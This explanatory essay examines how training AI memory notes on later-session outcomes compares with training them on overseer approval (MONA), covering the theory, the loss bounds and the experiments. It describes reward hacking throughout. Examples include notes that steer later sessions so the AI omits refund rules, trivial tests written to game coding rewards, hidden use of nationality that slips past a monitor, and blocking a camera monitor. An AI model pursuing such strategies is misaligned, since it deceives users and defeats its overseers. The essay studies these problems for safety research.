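# The capability cost of training AI memory without rewarding its later payoff

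## How a memory write can be rewarded, and why its payoff might be withheld

An AI agent with persistent memory is a language model that can store text in one session (a continuous conversation or task run) and read it in a later one. The agent keeps this text in an external store, typically a list of short notes, and nothing else carries over between sessions. A memory write adds, changes or deletes one of these notes.

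Suppose a user asks an assistant for a flight to Lisbon and mentions that they never travel before nine in the morning. If the assistant saves this preference to memory, the note barely helps with the current search, because the preference is already in the conversation. Any value the note has comes later, when the same user wants a train to Lyon and a new instance of the assistant reads the memory store.

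Developers can train models to write better notes, but first they must decide what counts as evidence that a note was worth writing. The best evidence is what happens in later sessions, but rewarding notes on that basis can also favour notes that influence those sessions whether or not the user benefits. A developer who doesn't use that evidence avoids this pressure but may end up with worse memory, and theory and experiments are needed to establish how much worse.

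### Reward, episodes and credit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward. It may cover part of a session, one whole session, or several in a row.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which action earned the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, describes agents that work through 10 to 100 or more turns, and often hundreds of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments), with a single score at the end. Common algorithms spread that score evenly across the actions, so a wrong tool call at turn three receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

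Memory makes this harder in two ways. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* that a write in an early session may matter only when a much later question touches on it. Most writes therefore receive no direct evidence of whether they helped. Writes also change the conditions the agent works under next. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-R2* that two attempts that store different things in session two no longer start session three under the same conditions, so comparing their final scores is not a fair way to judge the individual writes.

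### Five sources of credit for one note

Credit for the note about early travel can come from five sources. They are roughly ordered by how much the reward includes of what actually happens after the write.

Imitation training uses no reward. The model copies example behaviour, usually from a stronger model. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a baseline version of their memory agent to copy memory operations produced by GPT-5. Copying teaches the format and a sensible first idea of what to keep, but Fei and colleagues note that it cannot rank the many acceptable ways of recording something by how useful they turn out to be. "Prefers later flights" and "never travels before 9 a.m." would both pass as good notes, but only the second helps when the user needs a train to Lyon. If the stronger model learned its habits from outcomes, the model that copies it inherits them,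 so imitation may not withhold the later payoff as completely as it seems to.

The next step up is approval by forecast. An overseer, human or model, reads the note and estimates how useful it will be, without seeing any later session, and that estimate is the reward. *All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. A separate model grades each of the agent's actions (searching, adding a note, skipping, stopping), and the agent is rewarded with these grades instead of a score for the final answer. But the grading model receives the correct answer and the passages that support it, and the agent sees the question while it takes notes. An overseer of the travel assistant would not know what the user will ask in March or what the right reply will be.

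A developer can also test the memory just after the write. For Memory-R1, Yan and colleagues let the agent add, update, delete or leave an entry alone, then pass the resulting memory to a second model that uses it to answer a question. An exactly correct answer earns the reward. In their example, a user adopts a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. An untrained system treats the second remark as a contradiction and deletes the entry about Buddy, an error that a question about the number of dogs would expose. The second model is called a frozen answerer because it stays fixed throughout. Fei and colleagues explain that if it learned alongside the writer, scores could rise because it got better at reading the notes, even if the notes stayed poor. This test measures a real effect of the write, but only on questions chosen by someone who has already guessed which facts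 will matter.

The next source of reward is the result of the current episode (per-episode credit). If an episode is one session, the note about early travel earns credit when the Lisbon search goes well, but none for the train to Lyon. *MemPO* (2026) describes an agent, MEM1, that was trained this way. Its memory was part of the model's reasoning, and reinforcement learning trained the two together with no separate objective for memory. Under such a rule, a useless note may gain credit because the session succeeded, and a valuable one may lose credit because the session failed. The model can learn to write for later sessions only as a by-product of learning to write for the present one.

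At the top, results in later sessions flow back to the write. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give the plainest version of this cross-episode credit. Their agent plays a game or carries out a shopping task, writes a reflection on the attempt, and tries again with the reflection in view. Leaving out a smaller discount that applies within each attempt, the credit for an action is:

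credit = reward in this episode + γ × reward in the next + γ² × reward in the one after, and so on

γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far credit reaches. At Jiang's default of 0.6, a reward of 1 that arrives two episodes later adds 0.36 to an episode's credit. At zero, each episode is credited only with its own reward. The reflection, which is a memory write, is trained on the reward of the following episode. *MAGE* (2026) uses a similar sum but rewards each episode for its improvement over the one before. In Jiang's setup, the episodes are repeated attempts at one task from the same starting point, whereas a real user may return later with a different request.

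Real systems mix these sources. Fei and colleagues begin with a stronger model's word-by-word guidance and then set questions for a frozen answerer. Some questions concern a single stretch of about ten turns. Others draw on several stretches, possibly from different sessions, and the credit goes to whichever stretch supplied the evidence. For Memory-R2, Yan and colleagues score the same questions on the memory right after a session and again on the memory left after all sessions, when later edits may have erased the answer.

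### Six ways of building approval

Approval is a range of designs in its own right. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out that range for a training method of the same name, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, in which an agent learns only from the reward for its next step and an overseer's judgement supplies the foresight. They list six ways of producing that judgement, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Applied to the travel note, they are:

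1. The overseer imagines finishing the work personally and approves the note if it would help.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the note will be if the agent carries on, without observing what the agent then does.
3. The overseer hands the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
4. The overseer finishes the work, in a simulator or in reality, and the score reached sets the approval.
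5. The agent finishes the work in a simulator, and the approval reflects what happens there.
6. The agent finishes the work in the real environment, and the approval equals what ordinary reinforcement learning would have computed.

Approval depends more on achieved results further down the list. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this dependence raises observed reward and lowers safety, and they expect the second way to be right in many cases. The third way is already vulnerable because a market that predicts the agent's score will also reflect a trick that raises the score, and the overseer will then unknowingly approve the trick. So far, their ordering rests mostly on argument. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test it in a small grid game but left the fourth and fifth ways for later work.

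The ladder of credit sources lines up with this list only in part.

| Source of credit for the note | Nearest way of building approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | No reward exists, so no one approves anything |
| Approval by forecast | 1, 2 or 3 | Someone predicts the note's use before it happens |
| Question to a frozen answerer | 4 | A fixed model other than the agent acts on the note, and its result sets the reward |
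| Result of the current episode | None | The reward is a real result, but it stops at the end of the episode |
| Results in later sessions | 5 if the sessions are simulated, 6 if they are real | The agent's own later conduct produces the reward |

The row for the frozen answerer is somewhat doubtful. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish an episode and used its result as approval, unwanted strategies came back because the agent learned to steer the frozen model. An agent has little room to do this when the frozen model answers a factual question about travel times, but much more when it has to please a simulated customer, so the frozen answerer's safety depends heavily on the test task.

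Per-episode credit instead corresponds to making the step a whole session. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning within the session and gets no credit for what happens afterward. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the step no larger than the biggest unit the overseer can judge accurately, and a long working session may well exceed that.

### Why a developer might stop at a low rung

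Reward from later sessions trains an agent to influence those sessions, and the reward calculation does not distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose users rate the travel assistant after each booking. A note that reads "finds fare conditions tedious, keep it short" looks like an ordinary preference. If it leads the assistant to skip the refund rules in the March session, and the user, unaware of the omission, gives five stars, cross-episode credit strengthens the habit of writing such notes. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns high reward through at least two steps that are each insufficient alone. A person who inspects either session may find nothing wrong. With enough training, the useful notes could also drift into phrasings whose effect on later copies no one can explain, and developers can patch only behaviour that someone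 has noticed. If reward stops at the session boundary, or comes from a forecast, the note's actual effect in March earns nothing, so training does not reinforce a strategy that depends on it. This removes only the incentives that come from this training. A model may pursue such strategies for other reasons, and an agent trained on approval still gains by making a single note look better to the overseer than it is.

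### What withholding costs

Training memory without rewarding its later payoff removes useful surprises along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, and an overseer who rewarded only moves that looked promising would not have encouraged it. A memory agent might likewise find a very effective way of keeping notes that no overseer would have expected to work.

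Capability cost is the true performance lost by choosing one training design over another with the same model, data and compute. True performance is how well the agent does what its developers wanted. Experiments estimate it with a separate check that plays no part in training. Training instead uses observed reward, which is the number that the training procedure computes, such as a star rating or the number of correct quiz answers.

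Observed reward and capability can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, an assistant that learned from later ratings averages 4.6 stars, and one that learned from forecasts averages 4.3. An independent audit finds that the first booked a suitable trip 70% of the time and the second 74%. Withholding the ratings lowered observed reward by 0.3 stars but improved capability by four percentage points, so the capability cost was negative. Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern in a programming task, where the agent with the lower training reward wrote code that did better on held-out tests. A method that does not optimize total reward will almost inevitably have a lower observed reward, so a lower reward alone is weak evidence of a capability cost.

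Rewarding recall alone favours storing everything, which raises costs and clutters retrieval. Fei and colleagues therefore penalize growth of the memory store and add trap questions about material that should never have been stored, such as the assistant's own pleasantries.

### The ideal comparison

To measure the capability cost cleanly, researchers would train two copies of one model that differ only in whether reward from later sessions also goes to earlier memory writes. Both copies would start with the same stored memory and train on the same sessions, with the same number of attempts, compute, retrieval system and fixed answerer. Any forecast from an overseer would go to both, because the extra information would otherwise favour one. Both would then serve new users over many sessions, and researchers would score them with a check that neither had trained against. Repeating the experiment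 several times with different random seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

Farquhar and colleagues use this design for credit within an episode. Their two agents receive the same supervision and differ only in how far back reward is credited, but the tasks involve no memory across sessions. Jiang and colleagues match the number of attempts, comparing 24 independent attempts under ordinary reinforcement learning with eight series of three under their own method, which takes about twice as long to train. However, that comparison changes two things at once, because the ordinary agent gets no cross-episode credit and also never practises reading its own reflections during training. Varying γ within their method isolates the effect of the credit rule better.

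The imitation baseline in Memory-R1 has the same architecture and training data as the reinforcement-learning version, which removes two common confounds. But the baseline learns from GPT-5's choices and the reinforcement-learning version learns from quiz results, so the gap between them reflects both the credit rule and the quality of the teacher. Fei and colleagues varied only the memory writer in their tests, but they ran no trials that removed one part of the reward at a time. A developer therefore cannot use their scores to work out how much performance would drop if the questions that span sessions were removed from the reward.

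## What theory predicts about the loss

A developer's loss from withholding the later payoff depends mainly on how well an overseer can forecast that payoff. The agent loses nothing if the forecasts are accurate, but it can lose most of the value that memory adds if they are poor or absent. Simple mathematics gives the exact relation between forecast quality and loss for a single note, and an upper bound on the loss in general, though the bound can be too high to be useful.

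### Four training objectives

Farquhar and colleagues compare objectives that differ in how much of the future counts towards an action's score. The reward is r(0) at the current step, r(1) at the next, and so on up to r(n) at the last. Under each objective, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected score.

| Objective | Score of an action |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … + γⁿ r(n) |
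| Purely short-sighted | r(0) |
| MONA | r(0) + A(0) |
| M-step version | r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γᴹ r(M) + A(M+1) |

The discount γ works as in the formula for cross-episode credit. Setting it to zero turns the ordinary objective into the purely short-sighted one. The approval, A(0), is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves later prospects. A step can be a single action or, as in the examples below, a whole session.

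The M-step version lies between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent gets credit for real rewards up to M steps ahead, and the overseer's approval replaces all rewards after that. M cuts off later rewards instead of shrinking them gradually as a discount would. Rewards beyond the window still have an indirect effect, because they shape how the agent acts in later steps, and those actions affect the rewards inside the window.

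A longer window usually gives a more capable agent, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the best possible total, and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The path with the higher immediate reward happens to have the highest total, but a reward at the second step leads the two-step agent to choose the other path. Only optimizing over the full task guarantees the highest observed reward.

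### What each objective does with one note

Suppose the effort of saving the note about early travel lowers today's reward by 0.10, and the note raises reward by 0.04 in each of five later sessions. The note's total value is −0.10 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.10, so a good agent writes it.

Per-episode credit includes only the cost. The agent learns never to write the note and loses 0.10 each time the opportunity comes up.

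Cross-episode credit leads the agent to write the note only if it counts enough of the later gains. At the discount factor of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues use by default, the five later gains shrink from 0.20 to about 0.055. That is less than the agent loses by writing the note, so this agent doesn't write it either. The discount factor has to exceed about 0.78 before writing the note produces a net gain. With a hard cutoff and no discount, the window has to include at least three later sessions. A developer who doesn't reward the later gains may therefore give up less than it seems, because practical training schemes already ignore some of them.

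Now suppose an overseer estimates the note's total value. The estimates are right on average, but their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The agent writes the note whenever the estimate is above zero, so it skips the note only when the overseer underrates it by more than one standard deviation. This happens about 16% of the time, so the average loss is 0.16 × 0.10, or about 0.016. This is roughly a sixth of the loss under per-episode credit.

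In this example, the overseer consistently overrates some kinds of note and underrates others. If the overseer instead rated the same note differently each time, training would average out the errors and the agent would almost always write it. A shared bias does more damage. An overseer who tends to miss half of the later benefit would value the note at zero on average, and the agent would write it only half the time, for a loss of 0.05.

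### How much a wrong forecast can cost

The same reasoning extends to any task of T steps. An action's long-run value is its immediate reward plus the reward that follows if every later action is the best available. Suppose an action's immediate reward plus approval is always within e of its long-run value.

The agent picks the action with the highest score. That score can overrate the chosen action by at most e and underrate the best action by at most e, so the chosen action is worth at most 2e less than the best one. Now imagine that a perfect agent takes over at some point and finishes the task. Each time the takeover moves one step later, the total falls by at most 2e. After T such moves the trained agent does the whole task alone, so:

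loss ≤ 2eT

If e is zero, the agent loses nothing. Farquhar and colleagues prove this case directly by showing that, for every task, some approval is good enough for MONA to find the best policy.

A real overseer is more likely to forecast what would happen if the overseer took over after the agent's next action. The argument still works, but the standard becomes the overseer's performance. At each step, the agent's choice scores at least as high as the action the overseer would have taken, so its true value is at most 2e lower. Over T steps, the agent does at most 2eT worse than the overseer. It may do much better, but it isn't guaranteed to come close to the best possible result. Farquhar and colleagues prove the case without forecast errors here too, and describe MONA as making one step of improvement on an expert, while imitation makes none.

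These are worst-case limits. If e is 0.04, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.08 on the travel note. But the actual loss would be zero, because writing and skipping differ in value by 0.10, and errors of 0.04 on each cannot reverse their order.

Over many sessions the bound can become useless. If there are 100 sessions, each scored from 0 to 1, and e stays at 0.04, the agent loses at most 8 points out of 100. But forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they reach. If the overseer can be wrong by 0.01 for every session still to come, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 101 points, which is more than the agent could score in total. The bound then rules out no possible loss, so the actual loss can only be found by experiment.

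If the long-run value is measured in observed reward, such as star ratings, the bounds limit the loss of that reward and not the capability cost.

### Which incentives remain

The short horizon that causes the loss also makes MONA safer, which Farquhar and colleagues state as Theorem 3.1. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision, state and reward to whatever it affects. They then mark the rewards that count in training. The agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts.

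Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from today's note through every later session, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. The note still affects what happens in March, but rewards that come after the immediate one don't count for the note.

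If the overseer waits to see the March session before judging the note, the note can affect its own approval through that session, so the incentive returns.

The agent is also still trained to win the overseer's approval, which matters more when it has more options. Suppose it can word a note in 1,000 equally useful ways, and the overseer's errors in rating them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10. The overseer will overrate the highest-rated wording by about 0.32 on average. That is more than the later benefit of the travel note, so a persuasive but useless note could get higher approval than a plain and useful one.

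An agent with no incentive to control later sessions can still stumble on a harmful strategy whose every step looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues do not rule this out, but they consider it much less dangerous than training that searches for such strategies.

### What approval cannot teach

AlphaGo's Move 37 is a case where the error e in the bounds is large for the action that matters. The move's long-run value was high, but an expert would have forecast a low one. The guarantee of doing no worse than the overseer is of little use for a program that already plays better than any overseer.

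Agents trained on approval can still surpass their overseers. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so an overseer can approve a note they would never have thought to write. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest letting the agent explain an action before the overseer judges it. More actions can then win approval, although the agent also has more room to mislead. The loss is limited to actions whose value the overseer fails to recognize even after hearing the explanation.

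It is easy to see why much of what a memory agent should store, such as a travel preference, might be useful. The agent's equivalent of Move 37 would more likely be a compressed notation that later copies happen to read very well, or a habit of recording seemingly trivial details that turn out to predict what the user asks next. Overseers could learn about such things afterwards, as Go players did, by studying old sessions and revising their forecasts. Their approval would then carry some information about outcomes, but only in a form they understand.

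Go also differs from most tasks in having an exact reward, so a surprising move that wins the game is a good move. A surprising note that raises a star rating may be a discovery or a way of exploiting the rating, and Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers often won't be able to tell which. The net loss from giving up both discoveries and exploits depends on how common each is.

### Ngo's and Byrnes's objections

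Richard Ngo, whose criticism of short-sighted training Farquhar and colleagues cite, thinks it requires too much of the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. When training through approval, the overseer has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, and the training algorithm then credits the earlier email. To train a strong agent through approval, the overseer has to understand in advance every method the agent should learn, and may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent.

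The standard reply is that copies of the agent could help the overseer by arguing for and against an action, or by answering smaller questions about it, so that the overseer and the copies together know more than the agent in training. For memory, this helps with some forecasts more than others. Debate might show that a note is ambiguous or redundant, but it cannot show what a particular user will want months later.

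Ngo also doubts that the safety benefit justifies the loss of capability. Any approval function can be converted into a reward function that makes ordinary reinforcement learning favour the same actions, by subtracting the discounted approval of the best action available next from the approval of each action. Ngo's deeper worry is that an overseer who forecasts well enough to train a competitive agent must already be imagining the consequences in detail. For example, if an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, an overseer who predicts the later chapters to judge the first paragraph may be swayed by propaganda in those chapters. The developer would then have a less capable agent that is still manipulative.

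Defenders of approval answer that a small mistake in a reward function can lead an agent to seek out the misjudged situation from many steps away, whereas a small mistake in approval affects only the actions that the overseer misjudges. The equivalent reward function exists in theory, but a developer who writes a reward or collects star ratings is unlikely to arrive at it.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, expects the capability loss to be very large for AI powerful enough to transform society, and such an agent might be unable to do anything significant. He allows that the weaker systems of the time could lose no capability or even gain some.

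One of Byrnes's reasons is that the overseer lacks context. An agent designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. To reward this properly, the overseer has to recognize it as the useful one among thousands or even a million similar-looking proposals, which could mean redoing much of the project. The problem is milder for a memory agent whose step is one session, since the overseer can read the session and the stored notes. It returns when the notes build up over hundreds of sessions and refer to events the overseer never saw.

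Byrnes also expects trouble with actions that gather information. In another example, an agent proposes to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The overseer cannot check whether the agent is unsure, so training favours requests that look sensible to the overseer over those that resolve the agent's confusion. A memory agent has the same problem when it writes "unclear whether the 9 a.m. rule applies to trains, ask next time". The value of that note depends partly on what later copies of the agent would otherwise assume, which the overseer has to guess.

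Byrnes accepts that long, careful audits with AI assistance would reduce these losses, but doubts that they would eliminate them. Byrnes also assumes that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime, and warns that the argument may not apply to agents built on language models, the kind that write memory notes today.

### Why the loss may be small

Ngo concedes that short-sighted training would look more competitive if assigning credit over long stretches turned out to be a major bottleneck. This matters a great deal for memory because longer stretches add noise. Suppose that reward varies from session to session with a standard deviation of 0.30, for reasons unrelated to the travel note. The total over today's session and five later ones then has a standard deviation of about 0.73. An agent that learns from results by comparing attempts with and without the note would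 need about 108 of each to make the right decision 84% of the time, the same rate as the agent with the imperfect overseer.

If training adds up reward over 100 later sessions and the note helps in only five of them, about 1,800 attempts of each kind are needed. If the agent is trained on an overseer's approval instead, only the current session adds noise to the score, however far ahead the overseer looks. With unlimited training, rewarding results from later sessions would work better, because noise averages out but an overseer's consistent misjudgements do not. With a realistic amount of training, the agent trained on approval could perform better. Training over many sessions has also been unstable in practice.

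For some tasks, developers have no later outcomes to train on. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which argues for supervising reasoning steps, the research organization Ought gives long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research as examples. A note meant for a user who may return in two years is similar. The developer can't wait that long for the result, so leaving it out of training loses no capability.

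### How much data outcomes need

The noise calculation suggests that feedback on each step should need much less data than a single score at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that the difference can be modest. They consider a learner that sees only the total reward of each recorded attempt and fits a reward for every step so that the steps add up to the totals. Their bound on the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is:

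error ≤ constant × H^1.5 × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy under evaluation takes an action in some state and how often the recorded attempts did.

The result is surprising because errors on individual steps could cancel out in the total. Jia and colleagues show that they can't do so consistently if different histories pass through the same states. An error before a shared state would need an offsetting error after it, but what follows the state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Outcome feedback therefore needs only polynomially more data than step feedback as the number of steps grows, when it might have needed exponentially more. Even so, under this bound, ten times as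 many steps can require a thousand times as many attempts.

For memory, this weakens the claim that approval saves much data. It also suggests that accurate feedback on single steps causes little loss in itself, so the loss from approval should come mainly from bad forecasts and from cutting off credit.

Jia and colleagues also examine step rewards that developers compute from outcomes. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than a fixed policy's usual behaviour from the same state. An agent that maximizes the sum of advantages over a whole task finds the best policy. But this method does not withhold the later payoff, because measuring advantages requires running the later sessions and summing them gives earlier actions credit for later ones. Summing long-run values instead fails because it counts the same future benefit again at every step. In one constructed case, the resulting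 agent falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. An overseer's forecasts of long-run value therefore suit MONA, which never adds them up across steps, but could produce a poor policy in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Memory training meets the assumptions behind the data bound only in part.

| Assumption | Does memory training meet it? |
|---|---|
| The learner uses a fixed record of past attempts | Usually not, because agents produce new sessions as they learn |
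| The record covers the states and actions that the new policy will reach | Doubtful, because every new wording of a note creates a new state |
| The current state contains everything from the past that affects the future | Partly, because only the notes carry over for the agent, but users remember earlier sessions too |
| The outcome is the sum of true step rewards, and the true reward function is among the candidates | Only if each session has an accurate score, which an overseer's forecast is not |

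Coverage is the hardest of these to satisfy. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a language model's state is all the text so far, covering each state means covering each entire history, and the exponential gap can return. A memory store helps somewhat, because many different conversations can produce the same short list of preferences. A store with a few fixed fields might come close to meeting the theorem's requirement, but one that holds free text probably would not.

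Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to agents that gather new data as they learn. They again find that outcome feedback needs only modestly more data, provided that a single distribution of experience would cover everything the candidate policies might do. Without that condition, they construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows roughly with the square of the number of reward features if the agent sees a reward at each step, but exponentially if it sees only the total. Writing a note in one session and using it in the next is also a two-step problem, so the short horizon alone doesn't make outcomes easy to learn from. However, the faster agent in their construction sees the true reward at each step, while an overseer forecasting a note's value can only estimate it.

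## Experiments that train agents on approval instead of outcomes

Theory does not determine how much capability is lost. Farquhar and colleagues ran the most direct tests, comparing MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. When the approval was good, MONA did at least as well as ordinary training at what the developers wanted. However, each task contained a loophole that agents learned to exploit under ordinary training. Agents trained on weaker forms of approval have done much worse, though in one case the cause may be too little training.

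### Identical feedback, different credit

Two of the three tasks use a language model and have two steps. The agent writes a text in the first step and relies on it in the second. Both training methods give the same reward for the text, r(1), and the same reward for the final result, r(2). Only the credit differs (leaving aside any discount):

| Training | Credit for the first step | Credit for the second step |
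|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(1) + r(2) | r(2) |
| MONA | r(1) | r(2) |

Farquhar and colleagues train with MONA by recording whole attempts, cutting them into single steps and running the usual update on each step separately. The feedback is the same under both methods, so any difference in the agents' behaviour must come from whether reward from later steps reaches earlier ones. The second step learns from its own result either way, so MONA withholds the outcome only from the first step's text.

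This is a small version of the memory problem, where the text corresponds to the note and the second step to the later session. It is easier than the full problem because the agent reads the text immediately and always for the same purpose.

### Writing tests and then code

In the first task, the agent reads a short programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program that should pass them. The agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. A second copy of the model grades each test on whether the input is valid and the expected output is correct, but ignores whether the tests cover the whole problem. The reward for the program is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. The grade for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

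The loophole is to write tests that are correct but far too easy. Suppose an honest program of 300 characters passes nine of ten varied tests. It earns 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If the agent instead writes one easy test ten times, a 40-character program that always returns the same answer earns 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92. The grader can give either set of tests full marks, worth 0.10. Ordinary training then credits the varied tests with 0.40 and the easy ones with 1.02, while MONA credits both with 0.10.

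Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on 649 problems, with ten random seeds per method, and measured true performance with separate tests that the agents hadn't written. The ordinary agents earned more observed reward but did worse on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically repeated a single trivial test. For example, when asked for a program to sort a list, one of these agents tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

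The capability cost was therefore negative in this task, but little of that was due to the approval. As the example shows, MONA gave the agent no incentive to prefer varied tests to easy ones. The agents probably kept writing varied tests because the original model already did so. A memory agent trained without reward for the later payoff might likewise keep its existing habits, both good and bad.

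The task also provides little evidence about learning new skills. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already so good at these problems that training would not have improved it, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. Much of the improvement under MONA may have come from the model regaining an ability it had before.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the second step, the agent could write a program that lists each test input with its expected output. The researchers knew about this loophole and penalized long code to discourage it, so the result depends partly on that penalty.

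### Loan decisions without the forbidden information

The second task is more like a memory task. The agent reads an invented loan application, summarizes it without the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan. It makes the decision from the summary alone, so it can't use anything the summary leaves out. A monitor, which is a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads the whole summary and deducts up to 1 point for references to nationality. The decision earns 1 point if it matches the answer in the data and loses 1 if it doesn't.

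Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an agent could earn more reward by using nationality. They marked applications for acceptance if income exceeded expenses, reversed 30% of these answers at random, and then assigned nationalities to match the final answers. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it 100% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 points, while one that uses it can earn 1 point every time.

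Across five seeds, MONA agents reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. Ordinary agents scored well above that by using the forbidden information in a way the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' barely changed.

MONA gives up as much as 0.60 points of reward per decision, but all of that reward comes from information the developer wanted the agent to ignore, so none of it counts as a capability loss. MONA also nearly reached the 0.40 ceiling, so no other method could have made much better use of the permitted information. This is good evidence that the capability loss was close to zero in this task. However, the agent only had to pass on two numbers, income and expenses, which almost any competent summary would include. A memory agent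 often has to choose among details whose later use is far less obvious.

The approval had little effect here either. The average deduction stayed below 0.002 points under both methods, so the summary writer had almost nothing to learn from the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded references to nationality, and the results were similar. They suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before training.

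MONA's improvement came mostly from the second step. When a frozen copy of the original model made decisions from the trained agent's summaries, it earned about half as much as the agent did. The agent had learned to make better use of fairly ordinary summaries. Memory agents might benefit too, since a developer can train an agent to read its notes well without crediting the session that produced them.

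### How far ahead the agent looks

The third task, which allows longer plans, is a game on a small grid, usually four squares by four. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box that goes in earns 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and the game lasts at most 50 moves. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. The agent never receives the score the developers care about, which adds 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second.

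In this game, the approval is a forecast of later results. Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best way to play as intended and used the expected future score from each position as the approval. They varied the number of steps the agent looked ahead and added random errors to the approval. For the main results, they calculated the agents' behaviour exactly instead of training them by trial and error.

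With perfect approval and a one-step horizon (MONA), the agent played as intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, agents with short horizons failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to play well. Even when the approval had large errors, some horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

Noise is so damaging at short horizons because of the scoring. A wrong move usually adds about two moves, which lowers the score by 0.02 points. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels tested, hides this difference almost completely. An agent that looks further ahead can see the full point for getting a box into the hole, so it depends less on the approval.

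Very bad approval can be worse than none. An agent without approval needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all, but it blocked the camera less often than one with very noisy approval. If overseers know little about which notes will help, rating the notes could therefore do more harm than leaving them unrated.

How far an agent can safely look ahead depends on how many steps the hack takes. In another version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three partly transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it started hacking. Developers usually won't know in advance how many steps a hack takes. In memory training, the shortest hack across sessions is for the agent to write a harmful note in one session and read it in the next, so extending credit by even one session is enough to reward it.

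Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the game by trial and error. Averaged over ten runs, MONA led to the intended behaviour, while ordinary training led to hacking. They then started MONA with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the trick in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the game. Since this agent already knew the trick, MONA must do more than make agents less likely to discover it.

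Agents trained the ordinary way don't always earn the extra reward that a longer horizon offers. In a fourth task, which the researchers left out of their main results as inconclusive, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent could afford to pay more than the other in exactly half the auctions, so both would have gained by taking turns to win at a very low price. The MONA agents learned from one auction at a time and bid up to their limits. The ordinary agents learned from the whole series and sometimes tried to coordinate, which raised their rewards, but they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits.

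The researchers mostly blame the training setup, in which both agents kept changing and the episodes were much longer. Training that assigns credit across many memory sessions could have similar problems.

### Approval from a frozen model

An overseer's opinion can be wrong, so a developer might prefer to base approval on a result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model used it to make a decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but the hacking returned, with the agent learning to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality.

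The reward for the summary depended partly on the frozen model's decision, so the agent had an incentive to influence that decision. Freezing the model did not fix the scoring, which gave higher scores to decisions that used nationality. The agent was therefore rewarded for writing summaries that led the frozen model to use it.

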